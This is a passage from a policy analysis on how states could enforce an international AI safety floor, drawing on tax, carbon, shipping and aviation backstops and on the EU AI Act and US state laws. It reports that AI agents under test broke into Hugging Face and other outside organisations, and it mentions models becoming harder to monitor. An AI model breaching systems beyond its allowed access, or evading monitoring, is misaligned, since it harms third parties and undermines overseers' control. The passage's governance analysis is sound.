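Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the worker systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained full control of at least one machine in live use, according to the news report *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, and told Hugging Face the next day. According to the company, the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

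No country could have prevented this by keeping the main model off its market, because OpenAI was not selling that model. Stricter product rules might not have helped either. OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. If that is right, an inspector who examined only the products would have found the necessary protection, which the test environment lacked.

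Hugging Face is an American company, so the main victim was in the developer's home state. But the agents also used exposed credentials belonging to other organisations, and an attack over the internet can reach a server in any country. One incident, in tests designed to bring out hacking ability, isn't enough to estimate how often this will happen. It does show that a model can cause harm outside the company, and possibly abroad, before there is a sale to tax or a product to inspect.

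### A charge that credits what the producer paid at home

The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism is the closest equivalent of the minimum tax in another field. European producers of goods such as steel and cement pay for their carbon emissions through a trading system. Since January 2026, importers have owed a matching charge on the emissions from making the same goods abroad, minus any carbon price the producer paid there. The charge is still small because the EU is phasing it in until 2034 as it withdraws free emission allowances from its own producers.

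Suppose a factory releases 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in making steel for a European customer. The EU price is €80 a tonne and the factory's own government charges €30. With the mechanism fully phased in, the calculation is:

- full charge = 2,000 × €80 = €160,000
- credit for the price paid at home = 2,000 × €30 = €60,000
- amount the EU collects = €100,000

If the factory's government raised its price to €80, it would receive the whole €160,000 and the EU would receive nothing. The same reasoning supports a host country's domestic top-up tax, and in both cases the EU gains revenue when the other government does not act. European steelmakers also gain, because they no longer compete with producers that pay less for their emissions.

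Foreign governments have less reason to act first than they do under the minimum tax, though, because the EU charge covers only steel that enters the EU. A country that sells a tenth of its steel there would normally have to put the higher price on the other nine-tenths too, which could cost its industry far more than the border charge does. Producers may also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

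It is too early to judge the mechanism by its revenue, because importers only had to report emissions until the end of 2025 and are due to start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027. Some governments have taken steps the EU wanted. In 2025 Turkey passed a climate law that provides for emissions trading, and China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium. But Turkey was already preparing a carbon market and China was already running one before the charge took effect, so it is hard to say how much the mechanism contributed.

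A charge suits carbon dioxide because every tonne does about the same damage. If one factory pays the charge and keeps emitting, an equal cut at another factory makes up for it. But extra tests on one AI model do not make up for missing tests on another.

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes compute, the processing power used to train a model, as the missing unit, because cloud companies already meter and bill it. A regulator would cap the total for high-stakes training, and developers would need tradable permits for their share. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer according to its safeguards. For 100 units of compute, for example, a careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits, and a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 150.

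Christoph acknowledges that "Compute is not harm" and that developers might split up their training to stay below the threshold. The multiplier is the part of the design that concerns safety, and it depends on the same disputed judgements as before. The permits also apply to training, which mostly takes place in the home state, so a deployment-market state would need another point at which to charge.

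A tax at the point of sale could take the place of a top-up tax. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Developers commonly bill customers by the token, so at a 10% rate a developer would owe 10 cents on each dollar billed. The country where the customer uses the AI would receive the money, wherever the servers were. Unlike the UTPR, the tax would therefore reach a developer that has customers in a country but no company there, and like VAT it would be hard to avoid by moving production.

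Irwin and colleagues designed the tax to replace revenue that governments may lose if AI displaces workers, not to make AI safer, and they do not discuss a credit for tax paid in the home state. Their exemption for business use makes sense in a consumption tax, but there would be little reason to exempt an unsafe model from a safety charge just because a business uses it.

Counting tokens is less simple than it sounds. The same sentence can produce different numbers of tokens in different models and languages, and the developer knows more about the count than anyone outside. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check it in three stages:

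- The cloud company first tries to verify the reported count without seeing inside the model.
- If that fails, it applies a standard rate based on average use for that type of model.
- As a last resort, auditors examine how the model generated the text.

The first two stages depend on methods that researchers have not yet perfected, so for now the tax would need the third stage, which is the most intrusive. A company that runs a freely available model on its own machines could escape the tax entirely. A model that its developer uses internally would also escape, because the developer sends no bill for it.

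Suppose X adapted the idea by charging a developer €100 million a year, less a credit for action taken in U. If X credited a levy paid to U, U could introduce one and keep the €100 million without making the models any safer. If X credited safety spending, it would reward expensive programmes whether or not they worked. X could instead reduce the charge as independent auditors confirmed that the developer had met the floor. This version fits the purpose best, but U would receive no revenue for acting first. U's gain would be the €100 million saved by a company based there, which might be enough to persuade U to act if meeting the floor cost the company less than that.

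X would lose €100 million a year once the developer complied, so a finance ministry that relied on the money might prefer the shortfall to continue. A country that collects the UTPR has the same incentive, but the tax satisfies the public interest as long as some country collects it.

### Inspection, with entry refused until the defect is cured

Merchant shipping has a backstop that leads to repairs instead of payments. Each ship is registered in a flag state, which is supposed to make it follow international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. Owners can choose the flag state, much as a multinational can choose where to hold a patent. About three-quarters of the world's fleet now uses open registries, which accept foreign owners, according to Lloyd's List's *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states*.

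Port states can inspect visiting foreign ships. Paris MoU (2026), the body through which 27 countries coordinate these inspections, describes them as a way to enforce the rules when the owner and the flag state have not. Inspectors list a ship's defects and require the owner to correct them. If the defects are serious, they detain the ship until it can sail without endangering people or the sea. Port states can also ban a ship that keeps failing inspections. They apply the same rules to ships from flag states that never accepted the international conventions, so a flag state cannot exempt its ships by rejecting them.

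The Paris figures below come from IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*, and the Asia-Pacific ones from the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

| 2025 | Paris MoU | Tokyo MOU |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,474 | 35,546 |
| Inspections that found defects | 9,879 (60%) | 23,230 (65%) |
| Detentions | 688 (4.18%) | 1,255 (3.53%) |

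The Paris countries also banned 19 ships. Detention rates have not fallen steadily in either region. The Asia-Pacific rate was 3.67% in 2015, 2.31% in 2021 and 4.32% in 2023. These figures are a poor measure of shipping safety, because inspectors look for the ships most likely to fail. About 41% of the Asia-Pacific inspections in 2025 were of ships already classed as high risk.

Studies that follow ships over time are more informative. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and estimated that, among 874 repeat inspections, the number of reported defects fell by 63% from one inspection to the next. Some of that fall could be chance, since a ship found in unusually bad condition will tend to look better the next time. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (2007) used 183,819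 inspections from several regions to test for an effect on accidents. It found a measurable effect on the probability of very serious accidents, but not on that of less serious ones.

Many dangerous ships also go uninspected. TradeWinds reported research finding that more than 70% of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year. The pandemic probably explains part of this. The Tokyo MOU's inspectors checked only 50% of the ships in their region in 2020 and 57% in 2021, compared with 69% in 2019.

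The port state gains safer waters and better treatment for crews, but hardly any revenue. It has to pay inspectors, and a strict port may lose traffic to a lax one nearby. Regional agreements reduce that risk and let countries share inspection results through a common database. Member countries do not share the work equally. In 2025, China carried out 9,894 of the Asia-Pacific inspections, or 28%, and the Marshall Islands carried out 12.

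A flag state has some reason to act first because both regions rank flags by their ships' records over three years and use the rankings to choose which ships to inspect. Owners under a poorly ranked flag can expect more inspections and delays, so some will want a better flag. The Tokyo MOU's latest list has 32 flags in the high-performing group, 19 in the middle and 15 at the bottom. The incentive is weak for flags whose customers are willing to risk the inspections and delays. The Paris MoU's rankings had no major change in 2025, and the Tokyo MOU's members are looking for ways to handle a growing number of ships that use fraudulent registrations or certificates.

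An AI equivalent would let X refuse a new model until the developer had supplied the missing tests. Some laws already give regulators this kind of power over AI products. Since the developer would have to supply the tests itself, X would need enough expertise to recognise a bad test but not to run a better one. Delay would cost the developer sales, so it would have a reason to act quickly. U would have a reason to test first if X and Y accepted its results, because one set of tests at home could replace a separate inspection in each market. If X and Y insisted on their own tests, U would gain much less from testing first.

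Software is harder to refuse entry than a ship. A ship has to come into port, but people in X can use a model running on servers in U, or download a copy if the developer publishes the weights. Software is also harder to inspect. An inspector can board a ship and start the fire pumps, while a tester in X without special access sees only the model's answers and can learn little from them about how well the developer guards the weights.

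A model that a developer uses only internally is like a ship that never visits X's ports, so X cannot turn it away. X could still refuse the developer's other products until the developer controlled its internal models properly. Shipping regulators in the Tokyo MOU took a small step towards judging companies as well as ships when they decided to publish quarterly lists of good and bad companies from January 2026. But to judge an AI company, X would need evidence from inside a company in U, which U's own authorities are much better placed to obtain.

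### A judgement on the home state's oversight

The United States handles a similar problem in aviation by assessing foreign regulators, because its own inspectors cannot watch every repair and training session at a foreign airline. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states recognise one another's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if the issuing state applies at least the international minimum standards. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has checked whether a country meets those standards if its airlines fly, or want to fly, to the United States. The FAA examines whether the country has suitable laws and enough trained inspectors, and whether its regulator supervises airlines and makes them correct faults.

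The FAA puts each country in one of two categories. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. They also cannot carry passengers on tickets sold under an American airline's flight code. A well-run airline faces the same limits as a badly run one, because the FAA rates the country's regulator, not its individual airlines.

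The home state then has a strong reason to act, since only its government can get the restriction lifted and its own airlines will press it to do so. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015. Mexico lost its rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. Thailand took more than nine years, from December 2015 to April 2025. Its national airline had stopped flying to the United States shortly before the downgrade, so it had little to lose at first, although the Thai regulator also had serious faults to correct. A restored rating is evidence that the regulator improved enough to satisfy the FAA, but it does not show how many accidents the programme has prevented.

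American passengers gain from safer flights. American airlines can also gain, because they are allowed to add flights on a route while their foreign rivals are not. But American airlines that sell seats on a foreign partner's flights lose business. The FAA needs only a small team of assessors for each country, so enforcement costs far less than inspecting every aircraft.

For AI, this is the only one of the three substitutes that directly covers internal use. A regulator in U can enter the developer's premises, read its records and examine its security before anything goes wrong. X would ask whether U has such a regulator, with the staff and legal powers to do this. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, X could ask whether any American agency could have inspected OpenAI's test environment beforehand and stopped the tests. Proposals for "jurisdictional certification" of AI follow this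 approach.

X would give up some precision in return, because a regulator can be good in general and still miss a serious fault at one developer. The American exemption from the minimum tax has the same weakness, since it rests on a judgement of a whole national system. Aviation regulators also work from detailed standards that nearly every state has accepted and revised over decades. Frontier AI has no comparable standards, so X and U could disagree about what counted as adequate oversight.

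X could adopt the FAA's milder sanction, leaving existing models on its market and refusing only new ones until U's oversight met the standard. This would spare X's users a sudden loss of service. But X would often have less leverage than the FAA. The United States is one of the world's largest aviation markets, and most of the countries the FAA has downgraded need access to it more than American travellers need their airlines. An AI floor would often require smaller states to judge the United States or China, whose models their own companies may depend on.

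## What can deployment-market states already require of foreign developers?

The European Union can already order a frontier developer to take a model off its market, wherever the developer is based. Several American states and China also impose duties on companies based elsewhere that offer AI to their residents, while the United Kingdom relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. Some of these duties concern the product, such as the duty to publish a report with each new model. Others concern the developer's process, such as how it guards a model's weights, and a few concern events before any release.

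### The European Union's reach

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 2 applies these rules to any company that places such a model on the EU market, even free of charge, wherever the company is established. Unlike the undertaxed profits rule (UTPR), the Act can therefore reach a developer that has customers in the EU but no company there.

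A developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it releases a model there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the regulator's questions. It must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. This gives the regulator a contact in the EU, though the representative may have no access to the developer's systems.

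The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models. The developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the model's development;
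- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft.

Placing a product on the market triggers these duties, but most of them concern the developer's process. A company in California that sells a model in Europe must protect the weights in California as well as any copy in Europe.

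The Act gives little detail about how to meet these duties, so the Commission approved a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign has the same duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

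### From a request for documents to a ban

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It normally starts by asking for documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if a systemic risk needs investigating, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* of the amended Act, in the European Commission's online edition, allows access to the model through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or by other means, including access to source code.

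Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. If an early release were worth €100 million a week to that developer, a seven-week head start would be worth more than the maximum fine. Losses from withdrawal have no such cap, because the developer loses its European sales for as long as the model stays off the market.

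### What the Commission has asked for

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler is probably the better guide because his firm represents model developers. Both describe extra questions for developers of the most advanced models, covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mondaq reports that a separate set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

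In October the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and shortly afterwards Anthropic revealed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

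On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe and which models were involved. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed incident reports but did not always know what their own agents were doing. A reporting duty can give Brussels information from a foreign developer, but only about incidents the developer has noticed. Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said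 investigations could follow.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that escapes from a test. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers say this puts the companies' tests outside the Act's scope.

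The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI's agents did reach real computers, but OpenAI meant its test to stay inside such an environment, which weakens the argument that the exclusion does not apply.

The Commission has a better argument about timing. The exclusion covers activity before a model reaches the market, so it should not protect tests of a model the developer already sells in the EU. Once a model is on sale, the developer must also assess the risks from its development. If an incident involved both a released model and an unreleased one, the Commission could at least ask about the released one.

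A research model that the developer never sells is much harder for deployment-market states to regulate. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act but left the exclusions for research and testing unchanged. That law is dated 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

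The Act covers some internal use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can apply when a developer uses a model in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to decide which European customers to ban would probably be covered. It is less clear whether using the model to write code for its successor would be covered.

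### What Brussels can check from abroad

Experts in Brussels can test a model for dangerous abilities through an API. They can also read source code and safety records. The Commission may interview company staff during investigations, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports. But European officials cannot search a data centre in California without American consent, so they depend on records and witnesses to judge how well a developer guards its weights or controls its internal models.

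Even the records come largely from the developer. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to develop ways to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Act requires evaluation of very capable models without specifying who must carry it out, although Virkkunen says it requires developers to use outside experts for testing. The Code asks for outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

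The AI Office also has few people for this work. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies.

Most other market states are probably less prepared. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier AI. Most did better on laws and institutions than on testing and verification, and fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for sharing incident reports. The assessment relied on public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements between governments and developers.

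### American state laws

In the United States, California is home to most of the leading developers, while New York is mainly a market for their products. Both states' laws can also apply to foreign developers.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It does not require developers to be headquartered in California. A foreign company's most obvious connection with the state would be offering its model to Californians.

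A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must normally report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no general power to test a model or keep it off the market.

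SB 53 covers more of a developer's internal work than the AI Act does in one respect. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, even models they never release. The duty to report incidents is narrower. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face would not meet that test, though the law has other categories of incident, including some cases where a model deceives its developer.

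New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state, so it can cover a developer with no office there. New York amended the act to give developers duties similar to those in California's law, above the same revenue threshold. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois' SB 315, another state measure, also applies on the basis of deployment as well as location.

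The state laws mostly regulate developers' processes by requiring disclosure. State officials can compare a developer's conduct with its published plan, but for evidence of that conduct they mostly have to rely on the developer's reports and on employees willing to speak. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which partly makes up for the lack of inspections.

### China and the United Kingdom

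China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities.

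These duties concern the product, especially the content it gives users. Providers must keep out content that the state prohibits and use lawfully obtained training data. A regulator can check much of this from inside China by querying the service. The rules give the regulator far less information about how a foreign developer stores its weights or tests unreleased models.

The Interim Measures also let the internet regulator act against foreign services that break the rules. It can have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking the service. China can do this effectively because it already filters internet traffic at its borders. The threat has little force against OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their services in mainland China.

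The United Kingdom is a large market for AI but has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests models, sometimes before release, under agreements with their developers. These agreements can give the institute more access to a model than a regulator with weak legal powers might get, but developers can refuse them. Existing data protection and online safety laws apply to some foreign AI services but do not create a general duty to test a model for dangerous abilities or to secure its weights.

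| Law | What brings a developer under it | What the duties concern | Events before release | What the regulator can check from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | Product and process | Partly; it excludes research and testing | Documents, source code and the model itself |
| California's SB 53 | Training a large enough model, with a link to the state | Mainly process | Yes, through reports on internal use | Documents, incident reports and employees' accounts |
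| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | Mainly process | Much as in California | Documents and incident reports |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Mainly the product | An assessment of some services | The service and its official filings |
| United Kingdom | No frontier statute | – | Only by agreement | Whatever the developer agrees to share |

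### What escapes a law based on market access

A ban on sales does not affect a model that its developer uses only internally, like the one behind much of the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission could threaten the developer's other products only if the developer had broken a duty that applies to those products. The AI Act gives it no general power to ban a safe model just because its developer has been careless with another.

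The duties on developers of open-weight models are difficult to enforce. The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but developers of open models with systemic risk still have the full duties. If the Commission ordered a recall, the developer could delete the files from its website and large hosting sites could remove their copies, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them and pass them on.

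A developer can also try to exclude the EU through its licence. Meta's terms for Llama 4, for example, withheld rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there can become the responsible provider. That company can test the weights it downloaded, but it cannot fix poor security at the original developer and may know little about how the developer trained the model.

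Access through third countries leaves another gap. Suppose a consultancy in Singapore uses an American model that is unavailable in Europe to design software for a Polish bank. The AI Act can apply to the consultancy, because the Act covers foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output people use in the EU. But the duties for models with systemic risk fall on companies that place the model itself on the EU market. If the American developer has not done that, it owes the Commission no evaluation or incident report. People in Europe may also use a VPN to reach a blocked service.

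### Duties that do not give way

These laws differ from a backstop because they apply whether or not the home state has acted. In the tax example, once country Z charges the €8 million itself, the other countries have nothing left to collect. But if the United States copied the AI Act's safety duties into its own law and enforced them well, American developers would still owe the same duties to the EU.

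A developer could send the same test results to both governments, so the duplication need not double its costs. But the AI Office would still have to judge the results itself and could ask for more. The AI Act has no general clause that suspends the duties on model developers when another country supervises them adequately. Its nearest equivalent lets certain testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU certify high-risk AI systems, but those bodies check compliance with European rules.

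California's law does contain a limited version of the clause a backstop needs. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule on incident reporting if its standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule, and then does so, also meets the state's reporting duty. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies, much as a country's minimum tax can lose its qualified status. The clause covers only incident reports and only federal rules, so a French developer that reported an incident under an equally strict European law would still have to report it to California.

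## How would an ordered set of AI safety backstops work?

No published work seems to apply the minimum tax's order of claims to AI safety. The nearest attempt, Garbarino's *The International Tax Regulatory Approach as a Model for Platform Content Moderation*, concerns online platforms. It suggests that the states where platforms are based could commit to a minimum standard of moderation, as headquarters countries committed to taxing their own multinationals. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* would extend the minimum tax to the profits of AI companies, but its aim is to raise revenue, not to make their models safer.

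An ordered set of AI backstops is new, although researchers have already proposed some of its parts: certifying states' AI regulators, having states recognise one another's rules, and selling advanced chips only to states with adequate rules. The new parts are the sequence of three claims, a switch-off for each safety duty, and a formula for sharing the work among market states.

### Who would act first?

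The tax gives the first claim to the country where the profit arises. The equivalent for AI is the state where a developer trains its models. The parent company's state would come next, followed by the states where the models are deployed.

| Tax | AI safety | What this state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Host country (QDMTT) | State where the developer trains its models | Send inspectors into the data centre and stop a training run |
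| Headquarters country (IIR) | State of the parent company | Give the company's managers orders that also cover its sites abroad |
| Other countries where the group operates (UTPR) | Deployment-market states | Demand evidence and refuse new models |

This order also matches what each state can do in practice. The training state can act before anyone uses the model, while a market state normally has to wait until the developer wants to sell there.

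The mapping breaks down when the same state is both host and headquarters. In taxation, the low-tax host and the headquarters country are usually different. If Z undertaxes a subsidiary, U can collect the difference, and U had no part in Z's decision. But the leading American developers have their headquarters and do most of their training in the United States, and the leading Chinese developers do the same in China. A government that has decided not to require safety tests in its data centres is unlikely to require them of the same companies' head offices. The first two claims then both fail, and only the market states are left to enforce the floor.

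A close equivalent in the tax is the €6 million top-up on the parent company's own profit in U, which only X and Y could collect if U did nothing. The United States objected most strongly to this use of the backstop, and its companies are now exempt from it. An AI rule order would depend on this kind of backstop from the start.

If the parent company's state wants a safety floor, it could still enforce one after training moved abroad. Suppose the United States passed a strict safety law and an American developer responded by training its next model in a Gulf state with no such law. The United States could require the same tests and security at the foreign site, which would remove the benefit of moving, as the income inclusion rule does for profit. The order would also need to cover training split between countries. Each state could inspect the site on its own territory, and the parent's state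 could test the finished model.

### What the states would have to agree on

The tax uses a revenue threshold, but an AI floor would more naturally use the computing power that went into training, which a regulator can know in advance. Existing figures vary a hundredfold. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives 10^24 operations as an example. The EU's threshold is 10^25, and California's is 10^26, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes as the emerging standard. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations, so the two lower thresholds would cover it and the highest would not. If A used 10^26 and C used 10^25, C would be the only regulator of every model in between and no longer a backstop.

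Computing power is only a proxy for danger. Belfield defends using it, arguing that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing power, so Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust the computing threshold over time.

The states also need a common way to describe a safety shortfall. Where the tax uses a sum like €8 million, they could keep a record for each model that lists every duty, the evidence and what the developer still has to do. Some duties already have a scale. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for model weights. The third should probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached it. A record could then state that a developer has reached level two when the floor requires level three.

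*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups of countries that might write standards together, and considers a group containing both the United States and China best suited to a safety baseline of process and management standards. A floor for developers in both countries might therefore start with how they manage risks, where agreement may be easier, and leave disputed limits on models' abilities until later.

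Qualified status would work much as it does for the tax. A's rule would count only if A's law contained the duty and A's regulator enforced it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, reviews countries' laws and assesses 11 practical outcomes. Trager and colleagues recommend a similar assessment for AI. Granting the status separately for each duty would make sense, because A might test models well but guard their weights badly.

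American politics has a version of this condition. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a federal law should not displace any state's frontier AI law unless the federal law meets certain minimum conditions, and that even then the displacement should be narrow.

The switch-off has to be stricter than in the tax. X and Y give way once U's law obliges the parent company to pay, without checking that the money has arrived. U loses little if the company pays late, but a test that comes after a model's release may come too late. B should therefore give way when A's regulator certifies a particular model, not merely because A has passed a law.

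Garbarino also notes that once the home state has taxed the profit, "the game is over", whereas several states can have good reasons to regulate the same content, as they can for AI. A's certificate could settle whether the developer had met the safety floor, while B kept its own rules on privacy or illegal content. Alternatively, B could keep the floor's duties in its law and accept A's certificate as proof that the developer had met them. The EU would have to amend its AI Act to do either.

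One shared assessment would then replace separate ones in each market. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, already runs a system like this. The bodies that check products review one another's work, and countries may not repeat a test. Trager and colleagues explain that this ban stops a country from making the process more burdensome or political. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also proposes mutual recognition of AI rules, and testing platforms and benchmark datasets that countries would build together, which would help states that cannot afford their own. However, if the shared assessment missed a danger, there would be no separate assessment in another market to catch it.

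Finally, market states need a rule for sharing the work. The UTPR formula doesn't count customers, so the developer's sales in each state would be a better measure. Of the states with a capable testing institute, the one with the largest share of those sales could lead the assessment, and the other market states could help pay for it in proportion to their shares. If the states charged the developer a fee instead, they would only have to decide which state leads.

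### One developer and three markets

Suppose a developer in A is about to release a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A does not require testing. The developer expects yearly sales of €500 million in B, €300 million in C and €200 million in D. The floor requires tests for four dangers, and the developer has tested for two of them.

If each market state assessed the model separately at a cost of €3 million, the total would be €9 million. Under the order, the process would run as follows:

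1. The developer tells B, C and D that it plans to release the model and sends them its safety record.
2. They check a public register and find no qualified testing rule in A. The parent company is also in A, so no other state comes before them.
3. B leads because it is the largest market. Its experts get access to the model and find that two tests are missing.
4. The developer runs the tests under B's supervision. If one of them reveals a serious danger, it adds safeguards and B tests again.
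5. B sends the results to C and D, and all three admit the model.

The single assessment costs €3 million, of which B pays €1.5 million, C €0.9 million and D €0.6 million. If the developer refuses to run the tests, all three states bar the new model but leave the developer's older models on sale.

But the developer's staff may have been using the model for months by the time B's experts arrive. B can ask for records of that use and make the release depend on the answer, but it cannot undo what has already happened in A.

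Suppose D admits the model without waiting for the tests. B and C can easily divide the costs again, with B's part rising to €1.875 million and C's to €1.125 million. But the sales that the developer loses by refusing fall from €1 billion a year to €800 million. When Y dropped out of the tax, X collected Y's share and the group's bill did not change. B and C cannot make up for the sales the developer keeps in D, so each state that leaves weakens the pressure on the developer.

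A then adopts a testing rule, and the other states recognise it. A's regulator supervises the four tests while the model is still in development and issues a certificate. B, C and D may ask questions but do not repeat the tests.

| | A has no testing duty | A has a qualified testing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model? | B, on behalf of all three markets | A's regulator |
| When? | Before sale | During development |
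| What do the other states do? | C and D accept B's findings | B, C and D accept A's certificate |
| Who sees the developer's secrets? | Experts from B | A's regulator |
| What if the developer refuses? | It cannot sell the new model in the three markets | A can also stop it using the model internally, if A's law allows |

If A's rule covered testing but not the protection of weights, B would continue to assess security only. If A later cut its regulator's staff so much that the regulator could no longer do its work, the other states would withdraw A's status, and B would take over again, starting with the next model.

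A shared assessment gives A less reason to adopt a rule that would make the backstop unnecessary. With three separate assessments, A could save its developer €6 million by adopting a rule that replaced them with one. But if B already assesses the model for everyone, the developer pays for one assessment whether or not A acts. The tax does not have this problem, because U or Z gains the whole top-up by acting first, however efficiently X and Y would divide it between them.

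A would still have other reasons to act. Its regulator could test during development, so the developer would face less delay just before release. Trade secrets would also stay in A. Trager and colleagues expect states with leading developers to care a great deal about secrecy, and they want domestic regulators to serve as a "firewall" between those companies and international bodies. A government that did not want B's experts examining its best company's models could keep them out by testing the models itself. This protection may be the closest substitute for the revenue that persuades a host country to adopt a domestic top-up tax.

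### Certifying the state instead of the model

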